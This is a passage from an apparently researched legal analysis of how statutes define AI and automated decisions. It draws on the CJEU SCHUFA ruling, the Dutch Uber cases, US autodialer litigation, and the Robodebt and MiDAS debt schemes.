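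An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the company had already complied. The next court appointed an expert, who said the customer should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor had for her, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had treated her like everybody else.

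The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step does not count as an explanation, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

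A company could write, for example: *You would have got the contract if you had lived at your present address for two more years.* It can find this out by changing one fact and rerunning the program, whether the program is a hand-written formula or a frozen neural network. The duty is therefore easier to meet for opaque software than the French requirement that an authority explain in detail how an algorithm handled a case. The customer also learns less. She finds out which fact mattered, and so has something to dispute, but not why a company should care how long she has lived somewhere.

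If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

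### Two employees at Uber

SCHUFA's formula produced the score without human help, so the parties had no reason to argue about what a person had done. That question was central in the Dutch cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. EU Law Analysis (2021) observed that the argument over closed accounts was mostly about the word "solely".

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the Amsterdam District Court that software only flagged possible fraud, after which a specialist team investigated and two employees had to agree before an account was closed for good. The court accepted this in 2021 and found that the procedure amounted to "meaningful human intervention", as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports.

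The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had described its internal procedure, including the rule that employees must look at facts beyond the software's report, but hadn't shown how a person had influenced the decision about these three drivers. There was also no sign that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, which made real human intervention plausible enough. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, quotes the judges' view that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act".

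Both courts heard much the same account of the procedure. The first accepted it as evidence of what had happened, but the second wanted evidence about each driver. A company that relies on human review therefore needs a record of each individual case rather than just an organisation chart.

Uber's software searched for fraud with "dozens of rules", in BDK Advokati's words, and Article 22 of the GDPR covered the drivers it flagged. If people wrote those rules, a learned-logic test would have left the drivers unprotected. An unpredictability test might have done the same, since an expert with the rules could have worked out whom the software would flag.

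The Court of Appeal ruled on two related cases the same day. In one, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), drivers asked Ola about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and how it allocated journeys. The other concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices in advance and averages ratings. Fountain Court reports that the drivers' appeals succeeded. In October 2023, a court found that Uber hadn't complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

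### A fine of 825 million euros

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated account closures between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when their ratings were too low, and closed the accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the practice.

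The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL also worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the central finding as the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber rejects this. A spokesperson told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026. Like the earlier cases, the appeal may well depend on whether people did in practice what the policy said.

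The timing of human review may also matter. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. If an employee reviews a suspension a week later and lifts it, the driver has still lost a week's income. A statute can explicitly require review before a decision takes effect, although it would have to allow a short suspension without review in urgent cases, such as when a driver is accused of assault.

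The size of the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber doesn't settle the law. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR.

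Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposal, which is separate from the revision of the AI Act, would let a company automate a decision even where a human could have made it. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Since February 2026 it has generally allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and has kept the stricter rule only for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The British statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the question from Amsterdam into law.

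### A letter that was not a decision

A definition that doesn't depend on technology can still leave the person affected unprotected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a letter from the tax office offering to settle his debt for a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, which the letter said included interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

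An Australian tax official entered some details into a computer system that produced letters from a template, and he didn't check the resulting letter before it went out. The letter appeared to promise to waive interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Because the official had never made up his mind to waive the interest, the letter didn't express a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision has to keep up with technology, since machines now do some or all of the deciding without any human thought.

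The software did little more than a mail merge, so no sensible definition of AI would have helped the taxpayer. He lost because the Australian majority held that a decision requires a mental process by an official. The CJEU looks at the effect on the person instead, so it could treat a credit agency's score as a decision. Under the Australian approach, the less an official contributes, the less a citizen can hold the authority to, which is the opposite of what Article 22 is for.

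Drafters can stop an authority from denying that a computer's output was its decision. Some Australian statutes provide that a decision made by a computer program counts as the decision of the responsible official. A more general clause might read: *Any output that an authority communicates to a person as settling their rights or obligations is a decision of that authority, whether or not an official considered it.* The authority would then have to correct its mistakes openly.

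### How much human involvement is enough

American lawmakers have had to choose how large a part software must play in a decision before a law applies. New York City set the threshold very low in its 2018 law on automated decision systems, which covered any computer implementation of an algorithm that an agency used "to make or assist in making decisions". Almost any office program assists in making decisions, so the city's task force got stuck on whether formulas in spreadsheets counted, as O'Shaughnessy recounts. The wording was neutral about technology, but it gave the task force no way to exclude software that helped only trivially.

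California's privacy regulator tried to avoid this problem. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped those words. According to Rijo, these duties begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

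Colorado's 2024 AI law, since revised, set a lower threshold. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. To count as substantial, a factor only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The law therefore applied even if a conscientious person had weighed the system's output and could have rejected it. The software also had to be AI, so a supplier had two ways to argue that the law didn't apply.

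The laws differ most over a loan officer who reads a credit score, has the power to overrule it and never does.

| Law | Threshold | The loan officer who always follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing; a score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it | Probably covered |
| California's privacy rules | The output replaces human decision-making, or the business uses it without human involvement | Covered if she doesn't analyse the case, but not if she does and simply agrees |
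| Colorado's law of 2024 | The output assists the decision and could alter it | Covered, if the score comes from an AI system |

A business can stay below California's threshold by training a reviewer and giving her time and authority. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the review improves the decisions. Businesses can't avoid Colorado's threshold this way, so it covers more software that does little harm. New York City's law on hiring tools has a high threshold like California's, and its effects belong in the discussion of how companies avoid definitions.

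### A lawsuit without a definition

Discrimination law can apply to software without defining AI or automated decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. He claims the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

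Workday argued that the statutes didn't apply to it because it wasn't Mobley's employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the case to continue. The statutes also cover an employer's agents, and she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday the work of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, which people used to do. The complaint described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied. In May 2025 Lin let him notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, because at that stage the judge mainly asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

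The judge did, however, contrast Workday's alleged role with software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. This distinction resembles the learned-logic test, since a tool that applies an employer's rule such as "no applicants without a driving licence" leaves the choice with the employer. In this case, though, the distinction helps to identify who is liable, and a candidate whom a mechanical tool rejects can still sue the employer that set the rule.

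Liability under a law of this kind depends mainly on results. Mobley doesn't have to show that nobody reviewed his applications, although his claim against Workday would be harder if a person had really considered each one. He does need statistics on how the tools treated different groups, which Workday and its customers have. And he can sue only after the harm has happened, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a supplier to test the product before it reaches anyone.

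### Proving what a person did

Under Article 22 or California's rules, the parties argue about what a person did with the software, rather than how it was developed, as they would under a learned-logic test. The person's role is easier to prove in some respects, because a judge needs no expert to explain what it means to interview a driver, read a file or change a decision. The organisation also controls the records, and the Amsterdam appeal shows that a court can hold a lack of records against it.

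Whether a person really considered a case is harder to establish than whether she opened it. Dividing her working time by her caseload can expose the worst examples, since a reviewer who handles 300 cases in a seven-hour day has an average of 84 seconds for each. The rate at which she overrules the software is weaker evidence, because a low rate can come from excellent software or from a reviewer who hardly looks. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and she clears 20. If a later audit finds that only those 20 were honest, her review was perfect. If it finds 100 honest drivers, she caught at most a fifth of the mistakes.

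A regulator could test reviewers by including some cases where it knows the software is wrong and counting how many they catch. As with the trial for an unpredictability test, it would have to decide how many cases to use and what score is good enough. But this test measures something closer to the law's purpose, because a reviewer who catches mistakes protects people whether or not anyone could have predicted the software's output.

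Regulators have tried to describe good human review. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance added that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case requires it. A court must still judge a reviewer's state of mind from indirect evidence.

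Defenders of the neutral approach can point to its durability. A rule whose basic idea dates from 1978 now applies to credit scores and driver ratings, and a supplier can't escape it by replacing a neural network with a table of points. PPC Land lists recent uses of the rule involving ordinary technology, such as a Berlin court's ruling in August 2026 against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The people affected can also understand the test. A driver knows whether anyone spoke to him before his account closed, though he can't know whether a program fitted the weights. The legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber argues that meaningful human participation is necessary because automated decision-making is social as well as technical.

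Critics can reply that the approach relies too much on human reviewers. If the law treats human review as the remedy, companies have an incentive to supply a reviewer even if she contributes nothing and only takes the blame. A reviewer also doesn't make a biased score fair. In the SCHUFA case, even a conscientious bank employee could not have checked the weights behind the score. And the right to human intervention only helps people who know about it. In a Dutch survey reported in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for it.

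### Harm without a decision

Many harms from software involve no decision about a person. A chatbot may invent a criminal record for someone, describe a dangerous dose of medicine as safe, or write a thousand fake reviews of a restaurant. A delivery robot may knock over a pedestrian. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help in most of these cases, because nobody used the output to decide anything about the victim. Other rules may apply, including negligence, defamation, and the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. But a statute that relied on the term "automated decision" alone would leave out most of what generative AI produces.

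The threshold for a significant effect also excludes decisions whose individual effects are small. Rijo notes that Article 22 doesn't affect most advertising, since choosing which advert to show someone rarely changes much. Allocating journeys to drivers is a harder case, because small losses add up. If a program gives a driver slightly worse journeys than his colleagues, so that he earns 1.50 euros less on each, he loses 7,500 euros a year over 20 journeys a day and 250 working days. A drafter can deal with this by requiring that the effects of similar decisions about the same person be added up over a fixed period, such as a year.

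Some risks arise before anyone has used a system on a person. A developer that releases a general-purpose model can't list the decisions the model will contribute to, and a duty to test it for dangerous abilities has to apply to the model itself. Lawmakers who want to impose that duty need to describe the technology, whether by how it learned, what it can do or how much computation went into training it.

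## What thirty years of suits over "automatic dialing" show

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The restriction's reach depends on one technical feature, and lawyers have argued ever since about which machines have it. An AI statute that relied on learned logic or unpredictability would raise similar disputes for companies, regulators and judges.

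### Random numbers at 500 dollars a call

Around 1990, telemarketers used machines called autodialers, which made up phone numbers at random or in sequence (555-0001, 555-0002 and so on) and called them all. As Cook (2023) recounts in *“Pleas” Don’t Hang Up*, these machines sometimes interrupted emergency lines, tied up all of a business's lines at once, and cost people money if they paid for incoming calls on mobile phones or pagers. Congress prohibited using autodialers to call emergency lines, hospital rooms and mobile phones, except in emergencies or with consent.

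The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial those numbers. If the words after the comma apply only to "produce", any equipment that stores numbers and dials them is an autodialer. If they also apply to "store", only equipment with a number generator counts.

The act led to so many lawsuits because the person called can sue for 500 dollars per call, or up to 1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Courts treated text messages as calls, so a shop that sent one offer to 100,000 people without valid consent risked owing 50 million dollars. According to Ropes & Gray's *DC Circuit Rolls Back the FCC’s Expansive Order Targeting Telephone Marketing* (2018), plaintiffs filed more than 4,000 complaints under the act in 2017. Many claims before 2021 focused on autodialers, according to Skadden's *7th Circuit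 Finds That the Private Right of Action* (2026).

### A regulator stretches the definition

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, read the definition narrowly at first. In 1992 it excluded speed dialing because those numbers aren't generated at random or in sequence. But telemarketers were moving to lists of likely buyers and to predictive dialers. These dialers ring many people at once and estimate how many sales staff will be free when somebody answers, but one that works through a list doesn't generate any numbers.

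In 2003 the FCC ruled that predictive dialers were autodialers anyway. It argued that they had the capacity to store and dial numbers, that Congress had wanted it to consider new technology, and that exempting a dialer merely because it used a list would defeat the purpose of the law. It described the basic function of an autodialer as dialing "without human intervention", a phrase that does not appear in the law's definition. In 2015 it ruled that "capacity" included a device's potential functions as well as its current ones.

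In *ACA International v FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's reading of "autodialer" because it covered smartphones, which can generate and dial random numbers with the right app. Under that reading, a woman who texted an invitation to someone whose number she got from a mutual friend could have been breaking federal law. The judges also found that the FCC had contradicted itself, because in some passages it required an autodialer to generate numbers and in others it did not.

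Other appeals courts then had to interpret the definition, and they disagreed. Within months the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Marks v Crunch San Diego* that equipment qualified if it stored numbers and dialed them automatically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Split Among Federal Appellate Courts on Autodialer Definition Deepens* (2020) points out that this applied even if people picked the numbers, wrote the message and scheduled it. The Second and Sixth Circuits also read the definition broadly, while the Seventh and Eleventh required a number generator. A company could therefore owe 500 dollars a message for a text campaign in Los Angeles but owe nothing under this provision for the same campaign in Chicago.

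### The Supreme Court reads a comma

Facebook kept texting Noah Duguid that somebody had tried to log in to his account, although he had never had one. He couldn't stop the messages, so he sued, and the Ninth Circuit sided with him because Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

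The Court relied mainly on grammar. If a museum forbids visitors "to film or photograph the exhibits, using a tripod", most people would apply the last words to both activities. The Court read the statute the same way, so an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator either to store numbers or to produce them. The justices also thought this reading fitted the harms that worried Congress in 1991, whereas Duguid's would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone. Justice Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, compared his reading to taking "a chainsaw to these nuanced problems" when Congress had wanted a scalpel.

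Duguid objected that number generators were a "senescent" technology, so the Court's reading would soon leave the law with little to cover. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the act to update it. ABC6's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in text message dispute* reports that Democratic lawmakers and consumer groups complained of a gaping hole in the law.

Duguid also argued that his broad reading would not cover smartphones, because a person has to tell a phone to dial. The Court rejected a human intervention test because every device needs some human intervention and judges would have to decide "how much automation is too much".

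### Which numbers must the machine generate?

A footnote in the judgment said that an autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order in which to call numbers from a "preproduced list". Plaintiffs soon argued that ordinary marketing software did this. The campaign group EPIC supported a similar argument in a Ninth Circuit case.

Appeals courts rejected the argument. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in *David Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* that the machine must generate the telephone numbers themselves, not just a number that sets the order of calls. Troutman Pepper reports that the Eighth Circuit held the same year that picking customers at random from a database does not "produce" their numbers, much as drawing a raffle ticket doesn't print the ticket. The footnote came from a brief about lists that a machine had generated, and judges who looked up the brief read the footnote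 as referring to such lists. The Third Circuit took the same position and reaffirmed it in September 2025, according to JD Supra's *TCPA Turnstile*.

Courts also narrowed the meaning of "capacity." The FCC had read it to include what a device might do one day, but judges now rejected claims that a caller's equipment could generate numbers if it hadn't done so for the calls in question. Cook found four decisions on this point, and all went against the plaintiff.

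Cook examined 75 federal rulings on autodialer claims, issued while the Supreme Court's decision was pending or after it. In 53, the judge decided whether the complaint was good enough to proceed. Of those claims, 31 failed and 22 survived. The other 22 rulings came at summary judgment, where the judge looks at the evidence, and defendants won 20 of them. Yet half of the claims that survived the first stage ended in a known settlement or an agreed dismissal. People who receive a call can't see the equipment behind it, so judges let some of them proceed on clues such as identical messages. A company might then settle to avoid disclosing its systems, even if it would probably have won.

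Such clues now often fail too. In August 2026 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed an autodialer claim by a woman who had received dozens of calls and texts after asking a home improvement firm for a quote. She described pauses and clicks before anyone spoke, but she had given the firm her number, so no machine had generated it. TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026), a blog post written from the defendants' side, says that autodialer suits are near an all-time low while suits under the act as a whole are rising. It adds that the Missouri judge stated the majority position, but that the Supreme Court may have meant something else.

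The Missouri judge let the woman continue with a separate claim that the firm had ignored her request to stop. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) finds that the overwhelming majority of plaintiffs have moved to claims of this kind, or to claims about recorded messages. These claims have led to a new dispute over wording. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) describes a July 2026 appeals court ruling that people can't sue over texts under the do-not-call provision, because it refers to a "telephone call".

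### An employee to press the button

While the FCC's reading was in force, a company could try to stay outside the definition by having a person start each call. Hilton Grand Vacations, which sells timeshares and holiday packages, did this with a system called Intelligent Mobile Connect. The company wrote in its own *Brief in Opposition* (2021) that such equipment is more expensive and less efficient than fully automatic dialing.

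One group of employees started the calls and another talked to the customers. A dialing agent's screen showed the next customer's name and number, a "Make Call" button, how many sales staff were free and how many customers were on hold. When the agent clicked the button, a server dialed the number. If the customer answered, the system passed the call to a selling agent.

Melanie Glasser, a member of Hilton's loyalty programme, sued over these calls in 2016. The trial judge ruled for the company because no call could go out without a click. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Co., LLC* (2020), because the system didn't generate numbers and because it needed human intervention. One judge disagreed with the first reason but accepted the second. The court compared the click to telling a smartphone to ring a stored contact, which isn't normally called automatic dialing.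 In 2018 a Nevada court treated a similar product, the "Manual Clicker Application", the same way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018).

The click made very little difference to the customer, who still got a sales call at dinner time. Clicking limits the number of calls only slightly, since an agent who needs three seconds for each click can start 1,200 calls an hour. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was stricter with Uber, dismissing its employees' reviews as symbolic. But the Dutch judges had to decide whether a person had really considered the driver's case, while the American judges only had to decide whether a person started the call.

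The Supreme Court's 2021 decision removed the federal reason for having a person click a button to dial. Equipment that dials from a customer list is now outside the definition whether or not anyone clicks. Companies that had paid for slower systems could have kept their faster ones if they had been able to predict the ruling.

### Florida changes "or" to "and"

Florida moved in the other direction three months after the Supreme Court's decision. From July 2021, anyone in the state could sue over a sales call or text made without prior written consent using "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". The minimum award was 500 dollars, and a court could triple it. Bradley's *Upholding the FTSA Amendment* (2024) counts more than 500 complaints within a year.

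The word "or" made the law very broad. *Florida Dials Back State's Mini-TCPA*, in the National Law Review, explains that plaintiffs persuaded judges at the first stage of their suits that the law covered software that only chose whom to call, even if it didn't dial automatically. Under that reading, a click-to-call system that put the next name on an employee's screen would have been covered even though the employee had to click to place each call.

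In 2023 the Florida legislature changed the phrase to "selection and dialing". The bill as first filed would have copied the federal definition, including its reference to a number generator, but a committee removed that language. The new law also covers only "unsolicited" calls. The *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2023) explains that Florida's definition of that word excludes calls to people who have an existing business relationship with the seller. For a shop that texts its own customers, this limit may matter more than the change to "selection and dialing". People must now reply "STOP" and wait 15 days before suing over texts. The Florida Senate's summary of *CS/CS/HB 761* (2023) adds that the changes applied even to pending class actions that no court had certified.

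The business lobby Associated Industries of Florida (2023) argued that the bill would close a loophole without removing any consumer protection. That claim is hard to accept, because some calls that had needed written consent no longer did. The table compares the legal treatment of three kinds of equipment when a firm uses it to make sales calls to strangers' mobile phones.

| Equipment | FCC's reading, 2003 to 2018 | Federal law since 2021 | Florida, 2021 | Florida, 2023 |
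|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up random numbers and dials them | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Predictive dialer that works through a bought list | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Program picks the next person on a bought list, and an employee clicks to dial | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

The 2023 entry for the predictive dialer is uncertain because a firm could argue that its staff selected the numbers when they bought the list.

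### Lessons for a definition of AI

Companies stopped using number generators mainly because calling lists of likely buyers sold more, not because they wanted to avoid the law. So a legal definition can stop covering anything in use even when nobody is trying to evade it. A definition based on learned logic should last longer, since a fraud-detection network can't work without learning from data. But that depends on what the law counts as learned logic. In Poretschkin and Naeven's experiment, a scorecard with hand-made bands was nearly as accurate as one with machine-made bands, so a law that covered only the machine-made kind might become obsolete just as quickly.

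The autodialer definition also shows a weakness of unpredictability tests. Congress covered both random and sequential dialers. It had good reason to include the sequential ones, which blocked all the consecutive lines of a business, but an unpredictability test would have missed them because anyone can foresee the next number they will call.

Words such as "capacity" and "capable" can make either test too broad. Almost any laptop can train a small model after a download, so a law on systems "capable of learning" would cover nearly all of them, just as "capacity" in the autodialer law threatened to cover every smartphone. The learned-logic clause proposed for credit scoring avoids this problem because it depends on what a program did rather than what it could do.

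American drafters also can't count on a regulator to keep a definition up to date. The FCC tried for more than a decade, and the courts undid its work. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v McKesson*, the FCC's interpretations have not bound trial judges in private suits under the act. Lawmakers who expect the technology to change would have to give the regulator express power to amend the definition.

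The effect of single words carries over less directly to AI law. The choice between "or" and "and" mattered so much in Florida because the law set fixed damages for each message and let anyone who received one sue. The EU's AI Act relies on regulators and fines, so fewer people have a reason to litigate each word. A state AI law that let applicants collect 500 dollars for every rejected job application would probably lead to the same kind of lawsuits over wording as the autodialer laws did.

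An engineer can also check whether a machine contains a number generator, which is a distinct component. Learning is a matter of degree and of how developers built the software, so its boundaries are likely to cause more argument. But the technical feature matters more for some AI duties, such as checking training data, than for an unwanted call, which is equally annoying whatever equipment made it. The parts of the telephone act that people now use most don't depend on how the equipment chose the number. They apply if the caller played a recorded voice or ignored a request to stop, and the person who answered can usually testify to both.

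## Applying the tests to rules engines, scaffolded language models and agents

Whether a system counts as AI depends on the exact wording of the test and on what people use the system for, so scoring the ten test systems requires fixing both. The unpredictability test used here is the sample clause with the independent assessor, the thirty days and the 90 per cent threshold. The assessor works with pen and paper, and a system also counts as AI if she does no better than she would by always guessing the most common result. The learned-logic test is the clause proposed for credit scoring, which covers fitted weights, cut-offs and choices of inputs. The third test is whether the software makes important automated decisions about people.

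An accountant fills in the tax spreadsheet for a client. Two benefits offices run the two rules engines and send out refusals that no official has read. A lender follows both scorecards almost every time. A bank uses the fraud-detection network to hold suspicious payments until the customer confirms them by phone. The language model behind fixed templates answers questions for a phone company, and the agent does online tasks for a small firm, such as ordering supplies and filling in forms.

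In the table, a bare "yes" or "no" is a result that few lawyers would contest. The disputed results come with a reason.

| System | Unpredictability test | Learned-logic test | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax spreadsheet | No | No | No |
| Benefits rules engine | No | No | Yes |
| Slot machine | Yes. The operator can forecast a year's payouts, but the test asks about single results | No | No. It settles who wins money, but not on the basis of any facts about the player |
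| Credit scorecard built by hand with fitted weights | No | Yes. Past loans set the points, though the European Commission's paragraph on regression may point the other way | Yes |
| Credit scorecard with machine-chosen cut-offs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen fraud-detection neural network | Yes. The assessor is right about most payments, but probably no more often than somebody who always writes "not suspicious" | Yes | No. A held payment costs the customer one phone call; a closed account would be different |
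| Chess program with a hand-written evaluation | Yes. The assessor can read every line, but in a hard position she can't name the next move | No | No |
| Language model behind fixed templates | No. There are only a dozen replies, and most messages are routine | Yes. People wrote the replies, but a trained model picks one | No |
| Agent that chooses its tools | Yes | Yes | No. Errands settle nothing about a person; rejecting job applicants would |
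| Rules engine whose code a language model wrote | No, if the assessor can read all the code in thirty days | No. Nobody fitted this program to data, though the AI Act's wording could lead to another answer | Yes |

Only the tax spreadsheet gets the same answer from all three tests.

### Two invented laws

Suppose a legislature passes two laws. Under a Refusals Act, anyone who uses software to refuse people benefits or credit must give them reasons. The legislature has reason to apply this act to the two rules engines and the two scorecards among the ten systems. An Accidents Act requires constant monitoring, an emergency stop and insurance for software that may cause kinds of harm its makers did not foresee. The legislature has reason to apply this one to the agent and to the fraud-detection network, which might start to hold every deposit that customers pay to foreign hospitals. The case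 for covering the language model behind templates is weaker, because its makers can read every reply in advance and ask what would happen if it went to the wrong customer.

| Test | Refusals Act: misses | Refusals Act: false alarms | Accidents Act: misses | Accidents Act: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned logic | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Automated decision | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

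The term "automated decision" fits the Refusals Act perfectly but is the worst choice for the Accidents Act. The unpredictability test misclassifies every system the Refusals Act is meant to cover, but it makes the fewest mistakes under the Accidents Act. There it wrongly covers two systems, the slot machine and the chess program, and a short exemption for games would exclude both.

These counts need some caution. The term "automated decision" gets a perfect score partly because it and the Refusals Act both concern decisions about people. On accidents, the unpredictability test beats the learned-logic test by only one system, and the two would tie if customers' messages were less routine than the table assumes. The learned-logic test comes first under neither law, but it would under a law on the quality of training data, since the five systems it covers are the ones that developers fitted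 to data.

The table also counts each system once, however many people it affects. This favours the learned-logic test under the Refusals Act, because one of the test's two misses there is an ordinary benefits rules engine. Such programs have done a lot of harm in Australia and Michigan.

### Two debt schemes without any learning

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the banking regulator APRA. The scheme automatically used tax office data to calculate welfare recipients' average earnings and send them debt notices, according to the broadcaster SBS.

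The averaging caused the errors. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax data gave totals for longer periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, at 2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, the program calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars for each of those fortnights and bills her for 5,850 dollars that she doesn't owe. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

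*Accountability and justice*, which called for a public inquiry into the scheme, estimates that it raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

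In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a program called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. In one of the lawsuits that followed, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the program flagged a claim, generated a questionnaire, used "logic trees" (chains of if-then questions) to reach a finding, and began to collect the money.

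According to midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeal in that lawsuit, the questionnaires were multiple-choice and didn't explain why the program had flagged the claim. The program labelled anyone who failed to reply, or who ticked an answer that admitted something, guilty of fraud. Some flags came from rules that spread income over time, much as in Australia. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

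In 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times its yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015). It recorded 53,633 between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state found that 93 per cent of the cases it checked were wrong. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reports at least 20,000 false accusations, which implies that the state had checked roughly 21,500 cases, so the 93 per cent doesn't apply to all 53,633.

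Neither scheme would have met a learned-logic test, because people wrote the rules. Nor would they have met an unpredictability test, because a clerk with the rules and a claimant's file could have predicted who would get a letter. The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered them, unless a court treated the logic trees as one of the Act's "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The term "automated decision" clearly covers both.

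Human involvement would not have eliminated Michigan's errors, though. Government Technology reports that the agency later reviewed about 28,000 more fraud findings in which people had played some part. The error rate was lower but still significant. A law that applied only to findings made without human involvement would not have covered those findings.

### Whether ordinary law is enough

A defender of a narrow AI definition can answer that a law on AI doesn't need to cover such schemes, because administrative law already does. Administrative law, the rules by which courts check public authorities, applies whether a decision comes from a clerk, a formula or a neural network. It eventually reached both schemes. Australia's Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful in late 2019. The next year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according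 to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people in Michigan shared a settlement of 20 million dollars, an average of about 6,700 dollars each.

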